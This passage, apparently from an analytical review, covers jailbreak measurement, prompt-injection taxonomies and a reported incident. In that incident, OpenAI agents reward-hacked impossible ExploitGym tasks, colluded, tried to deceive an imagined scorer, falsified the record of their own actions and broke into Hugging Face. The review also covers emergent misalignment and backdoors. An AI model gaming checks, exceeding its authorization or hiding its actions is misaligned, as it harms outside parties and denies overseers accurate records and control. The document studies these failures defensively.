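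The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request before counting it as a success. It also proposes using only requests that judges assess accurately. Keeping the 41 most suitable of the 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. But this selection may exclude harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a developer protects a model with a filter that works like the judge, the filter blocks the answers that the judge would have flagged. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defence can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that both the filter and the judge miss.

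### Limiting what the attacker can spend

Researchers who can't limit how far a prompt departs from an original can still limit the attacker's resources, most simply by capping the number of attempts. A cap is realistic when a company watches its users. For example, Gilmer and colleagues suggested that a social network might ban someone the first time they tried to upload a prohibited picture. A cap means little for a downloaded model, which an attacker can query without anyone noticing. It also counts a short prompt and a long conversation as one attempt each, unless the researcher counts every message.

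The amount of computing an attack uses is a better way to compare automated attacks. Schwinn and colleagues include it in their 2025 description of what an attacker can do, because a real attacker has to pay for it. But they note that results can differ between software libraries even when the model, attack and test questions are the same. This measure also works poorly for attacks by people, since a skilled person may spend days devising a prompt that takes a second to run.

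A limit on a prompt's perplexity, which measures how improbable the prompt is, looks most like the pixel limit. Researchers can reject any prompt above a threshold, which makes sense if the real system has a filter that would do the same. Unlike the pixel limit, though, a perplexity limit doesn't keep the correct label the same, because a person can ask for anything in ordinary prose.

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues suggested stating how many tokens the attacker may change, so that tests would be comparable. They warned that a defence tested under narrower rules is more likely to fail when someone relaxes them.

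### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a stricter test than checking for a single flagged answer.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes an increase from minutes to several hours, and adds that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

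The time also depends on the subject and the kind of model. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This suggests that developers have to work on safeguards separately from capability.

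The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the institute's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This figure and the earlier seven-hour result may concern different kinds of request, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards had become slightly weaker.

Expert hours are useful because they measure effort that real attackers also need, and they don't require any limit on the prompt. But they depend on the testers as well as the model. Specialists get better with practice and can reuse what worked before, while another team might take much longer or find a shortcut. Automation can also change the figure suddenly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone shares a working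 jailbreak, other people may need only minutes to use it.

The increase to several hours is still some evidence that safeguards have made progress. It fits the distinction Rando and colleagues draw between average and worst cases, because a seven-hour task will stop many casual users but not a patient expert.

### Attacks with a visible result

Researchers can judge some attacks on agents without evaluating text, because these attacks succeed only if the agent takes a particular action. For example, an ordinary program can check whether the assistant sent an email to the attacker's address. Rando and colleagues agree that researchers can measure success directly in such cases, as they do with AgentDojo, the set of office tasks that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES.

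The researcher still has to choose an action that the user clearly wouldn't want, and attacks that produce a misleading summary still need a judge. Many simpler studies of prompt injection simulate the agent's environment and also rely on a judge, asking a language model whether the attack worked. Realistic tools and tasks take more work to build, so the more rigorous tests tend to cover fewer situations.

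Counting actions also doesn't limit the attacker, who can write anything in an email or on a web page. A program can record exactly how many of 1,000 injected instructions an agent obeyed, but another instruction that nobody thought of might work every time.

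## Harmful behaviour with no attacker

Barreno and colleagues defined a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities", so a threat model in their sense cannot describe harmful behaviour with no attacker. In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST also left out failures that occur without an adversary, though it acknowledged that flaws in design and implementation can cause them and gave inaccuracy as an example.

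This exclusion made sense for spam filters. When a filter misjudges mail without an attacker's involvement, it makes an ordinary error, which engineers already know how to count. But an agent can carry out a long series of harmful actions that look purposeful, even though neither its developer nor any outsider wanted them. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at another company.

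### How training rewards the wrong behaviour

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This raises the average score, whether or not the attempts become more valuable to the developer. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to get a high score for an attempt that has little real value.

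OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the July incident. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. If honest work succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task and cheating succeeds on 90%, training favours cheating but still sometimes rewards honest work. If the task is impossible, honest work is never rewarded, so any reward must reinforce some other behaviour. OpenAI sometimes set such tasks by accident. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using an interface that had no setting for the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and got the reward.

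A learned objective is whatever a trained model tends to pursue, which may differ from what its developer rewarded. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to write correct code or learn to make tests pass. Both objectives earn the same reward until the model can alter the tests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues a goal that improved its performance in training but differs from what people intended. Correcting the score can stop a reward hack, but a model can learn the wrong objective even if the score was right in every training example.

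### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw, and for some tasks that flaw could not produce a working attack.

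METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

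The agents had worked out early how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

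### What the evidence on motive supports

Statements about what an agent wanted or believed are shorthand for what it wrote in its chain of thought (the working text a model produces before it acts) and what it then did. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag the reasons those agents gave. Each agent could have several reasons tagged.

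| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis was limited to one main reason per agent, that reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. This differs from the earlier public account. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to find solutions online.

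The difference between 60% and 30% is weak evidence. METR did not have time to check the tags closely and considered the two motives hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis. It made errors, and METR worried that its summaries were too charitable to the agents. It had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, while the rest ran on an internal research model that METR could not question.

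There is stronger evidence that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and that at least some knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part or limited what they did, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed an agent's behaviour. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. It found little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving automated checks, and nothing in the two reports suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face.

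The agents' chains of thought may be fairly informative, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them and many agents openly discussed their cheating in them. But they can't show how the agents came to reason this way. METR's investigation did not cover training, so the only evidence on that question comes from OpenAI, which reviewed old training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident.

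### A test with the setting changed

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The company compared the plain instructions that researchers normally use with the system prompt and surrounding software of a commercial product. In preliminary experiments, such attacks were more than 100 times less frequent with the product's set-up.

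This is evidence that the setting matters a lot, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. OpenAI also reported only the relative reduction. If the original rate was 5%, a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 0.05%, which would still mean about ten attacks in 20,000 runs.

A critic could also object that the situation was unrealistic. Customers rarely give thousands of agents impossible tasks and several days to work on them. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

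But OpenAI's own review found milder forms of the same behaviour during training on ordinary office work. In May, an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to get around the block on internet access. Customers also sometimes ask for things that can't be done, if only because a link is broken. The incident is therefore reasonable evidence that an obstacle can lead an agent to break rules it has recognised, though it is poor evidence of how often agents will attack outsiders.

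### Bad code and bad advice

Reward hacking has an obvious link to the score, but Betley and colleagues studied harmful behaviour that had little to do with the training task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

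The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained to comply with harmful requests. It also did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent the examples imply matters more than the code itself. Models that showed the effect after training on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, unlike models whose safety training had been removed.

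The experiment was artificial in some ways. Few developers would train a model on thousands of examples that are all bad, and the researchers chose questions to bring out the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven across questions, so the rate depends on which ones researchers ask. Betley and colleagues mention a study that used real people's mistakes instead of synthetic examples and also found broad misalignment, but the bad answers were often incoherent. However, another group produced emergent misalignment by training on reward hacking, which developers do reinforce by accident.

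The causative game describes only part of this. If a contractor secretly supplies the 6,000 examples to make customers' programs easy to break into, the insecure code is a causative attack on integrity, and it harms the customers the contractor meant to harm. The dangerous medical advice comes from the same data but harms users the contractor never considered. If a careless contractor supplied the same examples by mistake, the trained model would be the same, but the old taxonomy would not cover any of its behaviour.

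### The model as the attacker

One way to extend the old scheme is to treat the model itself as the attacker. This works surprisingly well for the scorer that the agents imagined, which is a classifier that labels each attempt as honest or cheating. An agent that disguises a cheat is trying to cause a false negative, so its attempt is an exploratory attack on integrity, like "the shifty spammer". During training the attempt would also be causative, because the model learns from its own rewarded attempts.

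The break-in at Hugging Face is different because the agents attacked a computer system, not a learner. In the Berkeley group's terms, it was an intrusion. A security team at Hugging Face could describe the intruder without asking whether it was a person. OpenAI faces the difficulty, because it has to fill in a profile of its own model.

**Goal.** Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a cost function, but several cost functions fit the agents' behaviour. They may have wanted a high score, a solution to the task, or the success of the group. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give others information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, unless it thought its score was already lost, as some agents did. These goals could have led to different behaviour if OpenAI had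 told the agents that nobody would check their methods. An agent that wanted a high score could have submitted its flag and stopped, while one that wanted to help the group might have continued. Emergent misalignment is even harder to describe this way, because Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed", which leaves the entry for the goal empty.

**Knowledge.** Biggio and Roli's list of what an attacker may know includes a model's parameters. The agents' model consists of parameters but can't necessarily report them, just as a person can't list the connections in their own brain. The agents learned about the scorer from a published paper and from each other, and some of what they learned was wrong. Human attackers hold false beliefs too, so this is not a special problem. It is less clear whose knowledge to record. An agent that joined late could read what hundreds of others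 had discovered, so a profile of one agent would soon have been out of date.

**Capability.** This entry is the easiest to fill in, because the developer decides which tools, permissions and computing time an agent gets. It can still be misleading if the developer considers one agent at a time. METR concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached even with much more time, partly because some agents sacrificed their own attempts. The Berkeley advice to overestimate the attacker is useful here, and a developer can follow it without settling the question of motive.

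The order of moves also changes. In the Berkeley games, the attacker is separate from the learning procedure H. When the model is the attacker, H produces its strategy. A developer can therefore change the attacker by changing the training, which the owner of a spam filter can't do to a spammer. But the developer may also create the attacker without noticing, a possibility the games don't include.

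### The case for calling it an engineering fault

It may be wrong to speak of an adversary at all. On this view, OpenAI set broken tasks, rewarded cheating, failed to isolate its agents and responded badly to alarms. IANS, a security advisory firm, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

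OpenAI's own timeline supports this reading. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. The incident managers did not realise how significant the messages between agents were, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Explaining these faults does not require a theory of what the agents wanted. Calling the model an adversary could shift blame away from the people who designed the tests and ignored the alarms.

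The timeline also contains the best evidence against leaving the adversary out. OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found on 5 and 6 July. From 8 July, agents exploited a different, previously unknown weakness. The agents also developed a way to make the record of their actions show one command while a different one ran, and METR found small tests of it in about 7% of the transcripts. An engineer who assumes that repairs don't affect which faults appear next, or that the records are accurate, would plan badly for this behaviour.

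The two descriptions concern different aspects of the incident. Its causes look like engineering and management faults, while the agents' response to obstacles looked like an opponent's. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The experiments on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues, by contrast, give little reason to speak of an adversary. The model gives bad answers, but there is no sign that it adapts when someone tries to stop it.

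### Planted and accidental triggers

Someone normally plants a backdoor deliberately, but training can also produce harmful behaviour that depends on a condition nobody chose. Betley and colleagues deliberately created backdoors by fine-tuning models to be misaligned only when a particular word or other trigger appeared in the user's message. They also found that some models trained on insecure code seemed well behaved when they answered the test questions normally, but gave misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code. Nobody had planted this format as a trigger, but its resemblance to the training examples was apparently enough to make it work like one.

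A user who triggers the behaviour is affected in the same way whether or not an attacker planted it, and the cost function for a planted backdoor fits both cases. In both cases there is also a worry that hidden behaviour can persist through safety training, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*.

The origin matters more for prevention. A planted trigger is usually rare, because the attacker doesn't want testers to set it off. An accidental one can be common in ordinary use, like a request for code or a task that can't be completed. Testers may find it more easily, but it can also cause harm without an attacker. An outsider who discovers the trigger and uses it on purpose is carrying out an exploratory attack.

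Screening the training data could remove a planted backdoor if the defender recognises the poisoned documents. When harmful behaviour arises by accident, there may be no suspicious documents to find. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. An attacker could use this method deliberately, but a developer who trains one model on another's output could do the same by mistake, and inspecting the numbers would not reveal which had happened.

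### Classifying failures with and without an attacker

NIST's index of attacks on generative AI lists "Misaligned Outputs" as an integrity violation. Since the taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, this entry can cover only outputs that an attacker causes. A model built by a careless contractor and one built by a malicious contractor might give the same dangerous advice, but only the malicious contractor's model would belong in the index. A scheme that covers both cases has to record the harm separately from its cause.

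OpenAI's technical report does something similar for a single incident, drawing one set of lessons for security and another for alignment. It bases the security lessons on the assumption that criminals will deliberately use groups of agents, while the alignment lessons concern what training rewarded. Separating the lessons is useful for assigning repairs, but the two sets overlap, since better isolation would have helped whatever the agents' motives were.

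METR's questions about the incident could be the start of a more general scheme. They cover which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and what the test contributed. The questions apply even when there is no attacker, but an attacker's involvement could still show up in the answers, for example as a prompt injection among the instructions.

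The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove an agent and how training and deployment produced them. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the role of training, so outsiders still depend on the company's account of why its agents behaved as they did.

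## Newer taxonomies and whether the old words mislead

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of them use different criteria to sort attacks, such as the attacker's goal, the route into the system or the stage of a longer campaign. NIST's taxonomy keeps much of the Berkeley vocabulary, so it is useful for seeing which of the old words have survived.

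### One attack under four goals

NIST released a first draft of its taxonomy in March 2023 and finished editions in January 2024 and March 2025. It planned yearly updates, but its page for the report lists no later edition. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It keeps the goals of compromising availability, integrity and privacy, and adds misuse, which means getting around the restrictions set by a system's owner.

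It also separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as language models. An index that NIST added in 2025 gives each kind of attack a code, and five codes appear in both halves: data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning and membership inference. "Evasion", the usual word for disguising an input, as "the shifty spammer" does, appears only in the predictive half, and prompt injection only in the generative half. So for generative systems, NIST has kept the old names mainly for attacks on training.

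This division fits the evidence fairly well, since the causative game describes a simple backdoor better than either Berkeley game describes prompt injection. Membership inference is an exception because it has the same code in both halves. However, Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone can say exactly which texts count as members of a language model's training set.

In the generative half of NIST's index, prompt injection appears under all four goals, and indirect prompt injection appears under every goal except misuse. Data poisoning and backdoor poisoning each appear twice. The other nine kinds of attack each appear once.

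The repetition comes partly from the layout, since prompt injection is a method that can serve several goals. A grid with methods as rows and goals as columns would give it one row with four marks. The goals still distinguish particular cases, such as a leak and a false summary, but they don't help a team work out how injected text gets in or how to make a model ignore it.

Some of the headings also group attacks poorly. Prompt injection is the only attack listed under misuse, so a reader using the index to plan against misuse would miss fine-tuning that removes safety training, which NIST discusses elsewhere. A fifth heading, supply chain attacks, describes where an attack enters rather than what the attacker wants. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the index page that lists attacks on predictive systems and availability attacks on generative systems, so part of the list may change.

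### A ranked list and a catalogue of steps

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks risks for software developers. OWASP (2026) published its latest Top 10 for language model applications in August. According to SC Media, the risks are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

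The entries overlap because they mix methods, weaknesses and results. An email that makes an assistant forward private mail uses prompt injection and results in disclosure. It may also depend on excessive agency, if the assistant was able to send mail but didn't need that ability. But the list also covers harm with no attacker, which NIST leaves out. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, explains that excessive agency concerns damaging actions whatever made the model misbehave. Misinformation can also occur without an attacker.

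In 2026 OWASP checked its ranking against real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on the incidents and three quarters on a vote by practitioners. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. They put misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record.

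According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP thinks teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low incident count could also reflect few attempts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. The scan did not cover email, so it doesn't settle whether attempts are rare.

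ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts attacks by tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at a particular step, and technique, which is how they try to achieve it. A whole attack therefore gets several entries. This helps a team reconstruct an incident, but is less useful for giving an attack one label. ATLAS also includes case studies, such as the theft of data through Slack's AI assistant.

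### Sorting injections by how the attacker writes them

Damianakis and Psounis's own scheme, PIAtlas, sorts injections only by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or the route into the system. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker can keep that request fixed and still vary six other parts of the text, and PIAtlas has one class for each part.

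The table shows how often each class occurred in 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks and in 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant that had working defences. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | A matching defence | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Train the model to rank instructions by source | 99% | 99% |
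| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Mark data and instructions separately | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Decode the text before checking it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Verify claims of authority outside the prompt | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | Limit the roles a model may adopt | 14% | 4% |
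| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Check the output | 8% | 12% |

PIAtlas matches classes to defences, as Barreno and colleagues tried to do in 2006. But only 38.3% of the benchmark templates belonged to a single class, so a defence against one class may leave the rest of an attack intact. The instruction manipulation class does little to distinguish the templates, because nearly all of them belong to it. It is also the default class for any injection that fits no other.

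The last two columns suggest that people who face a working defence disguise the source and wording of their attacks much more often than benchmark designers do. A defence could therefore score well on a benchmark without being tested against the methods that determined attackers prefer. But the competition figures count attempts whether or not they worked, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this competition and another succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, which agreed closely with those of one human annotator on a sample of 300.

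To test whether six classes are enough, Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal. They found no category that required a seventh class. The test was lenient, because they could assign any category that didn't fit the six classes to another axis.

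PIAtlas also leaves out much of what made real attacks work. Damianakis and Psounis applied it to 13 publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three classes. In many of them, the decisive trick was in how the text was delivered, which PIAtlas deliberately doesn't classify. For example, an attacker might hide the text in a part of a web page that people don't see.

### Five attacks in four schemes

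The next table applies the published definitions to five attacks, and some placements are debatable. It omits ATLAS, which would describe each attack as a series of steps.

| Attack | Berkeley | NIST | OWASP 2026 | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page planted in training data makes a model write gibberish after a trigger | Causative, availability | Data poisoning, under availability | Data and model poisoning | Outside its scope |
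| An email makes an assistant forward private mail | Exploratory, privacy | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Prompt injection | Instruction manipulation, and others depending on the wording |
| A user gets weapons instructions by asking a model to play a character | Exploratory, integrity | Prompt injection, under misuse | Prompt injection | Scenario framing, if the request overrides an application's instructions |
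| Someone downloads a model and trains away its refusals | Causative, with no clear violation | Misuse, but missing from the index | Data and model poisoning | Outside its scope |
| A user floods a service with requests that need a lot of computing | Exploratory, availability | Prompt injection, under availability, is the nearest entry | Unbounded consumption | Outside its scope |

Respan and Invicti both report that OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning also covers fine-tuning a model to subvert it. This puts planted web pages and retrained models in one category, even though a developer can screen training data for planted pages but has no control over a copy of the model that someone has already downloaded. The older Berkeley scheme groups the two attacks in the same way, so OWASP's list is no improvement on this point.

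The planted page is hard to place in NIST's index for a different reason. The index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not under availability, so a backdoor that produces gibberish has to go under the more general name of data poisoning.

OWASP handles the flood of requests best. Its entry on unbounded consumption covers attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing but run up the victim's computing bill. NIST lists "energy-latency" attacks for predictive systems but not for generative ones. The attack also fits the old exploratory availability cell, since it resembles Barreno and colleagues' example of the slow image filter.

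### Twenty-nine names for one attack

Inconsistent names for attacks make it hard to combine results from different studies. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of categories. Some only marked each text as an attack or not, while others described the technique in free text. To compare 20 of the datasets, the researchers had to convert them to one format and relabel a sample.

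*Talk is (Not) Cheap* documents the same problem across research papers. It used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. Merging duplicates and variant names left 2,521 distinct attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

The same researchers then checked which attacks the public benchmarks test. They made a 24-cell grid of four targets and six techniques, covering only attacks on a model in use. The targets were safety training, the system and its tools, private information, and the availability of the service. HarmBench tested only attacks on safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo tested only indirect injections that hijack an agent or steal information. Together the three benchmarks covered at most six cells, and HarmBench shared none with the other two. Three further benchmarks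 covered no additional cells.

None of the six benchmarks tested attacks on availability, although one such published attack made a model generate 46 times as many tokens. They also did not test whether an injection from outside could get a model to produce forbidden content, as opposed to hijacking an agent.

The figure of six cells in 24 depends heavily on the grid. If the researchers had counted known types of attack instead of cells, the same benchmarks would have covered about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the most studied areas. The researchers set out to standardise the names, but they had trouble keeping two of their own categories apart. They credit InjecAgent and AgentDojo with testing indirect injections that steal information, but their classification puts no attacks in that cell. They probably counted such attacks as hijacking, because the agent has to act.

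These gaps are real, but the audit doesn't show that confusing names caused them. HarmBench may simply have been designed to study jailbreaks. The audit also doesn't measure any harm from the 29 names, though they clearly make it harder to find and combine studies of the same attack.

According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Two of the nine come from NIST, but neither is NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

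### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that people often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Another version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM01*, goes further and says direct prompt injection is "also known as" jailbreaking. Willison, who proposed the term "prompt injection", objected to this kind of usage in a March 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*.

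Damianakis and Psounis, who cite that post, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on a model's safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by its method, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. On these definitions, neither category contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that doesn't attack the safety training, while using role-play to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, even though there are no instructions to override. An email that gets an assistant to write forbidden content is both.

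There is a reasonable case for merging the terms, because the same wording can work in both jailbreaks and prompt injection. PIAtlas includes invented personas and instructions not to refuse, which both came from jailbreak research. A filter for such wording may not have to distinguish the two attacks. When a user types instructions that override both the operator's rules and the model's safety training, separating the two may achieve little.

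The case for distinguishing jailbreaks from prompt injection is stronger when a defence depends on knowing whom to distrust. CaMeL and FIDES, for example, guard against a stranger's email but not against the user. If a company's "prompt injection" score came mostly from jailbreak tests, its customers could easily think their email assistant was safer than it was. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that results on the two kinds of test can differ widely.

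Although OWASP merges the terms, it still gives good advice for protecting an email assistant from injected emails. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. This advice offers little help against role-play in a chatbot with no tools, where the harmful result is the text that the user reads.

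### Do the inherited words do harm?

Critics of the old vocabulary can point out that "exploratory" covers both jailbreaks and injected emails, which differ in real ways. A defender who learned about exploratory attacks from image research might train the model on known attacks. That did little to stop Nasr and colleagues, and restricting the agent's permissions would do more.

The word "privacy" has a similar problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that private data can leak from a model's weights, its context, a document collection or a log, and that each needs its own protection. Preventing a model from memorising its training data won't stop a search tool from showing employees documents they have no right to see.

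A shared word can also suggest that a result carries over when it doesn't, but newer words cause this mistake too. Damianakis and Psounis found that the templates in four agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, used only two to four of the six classes, and none used scenario framing. A defence that does well on one of these benchmarks has therefore been tested against only some kinds of prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Replacing the Berkeley vocabulary would not stop people from reading too much into such a score.

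The old words have also helped find gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* took its four targets, including denial of service, from STRIDE, an older scheme for analysing threats to software, and so found that no benchmark tested attacks on availability. PIAtlas could not have revealed this gap because it leaves out the attacker's goal.

Researchers can also use the old categories to find earlier results. A developer who recognises the poisoning of a document collection as a causative, targeted attack has a reason to look up the SpamBayes experiments, where the RONI defence missed most of the targeted attack messages. Researchers can also compare the share of poisoned data in those experiments with the share in language model studies, because both describe control over training data. The comparison has limits, since the SpamBayes experiments counted misfiled emails and the language model studies measured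 gibberish.

Newer labels are not always more stable either. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 list and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 list, so Respan advises testers to record which edition they used. NIST's "abuse" lasted only one edition. The Berkeley terms have lasted longer, although the meaning of "integrity" has shifted.

The documented problems are inconsistent names, gaps in benchmarks, and large differences in results between attacks that share a label. The claim that old words lead defenders to choose bad defences is still a conjecture, because none of these studies observed defenders choosing defences. Researchers could test it by giving security teams the same description of an attack under different labels, such as "adversarial example", "prompt injection" and "confused deputy", and comparing the defences they propose. If the teams proposed the same defences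 whatever the label, the choice of words would matter mainly to people who search and compare the literature.
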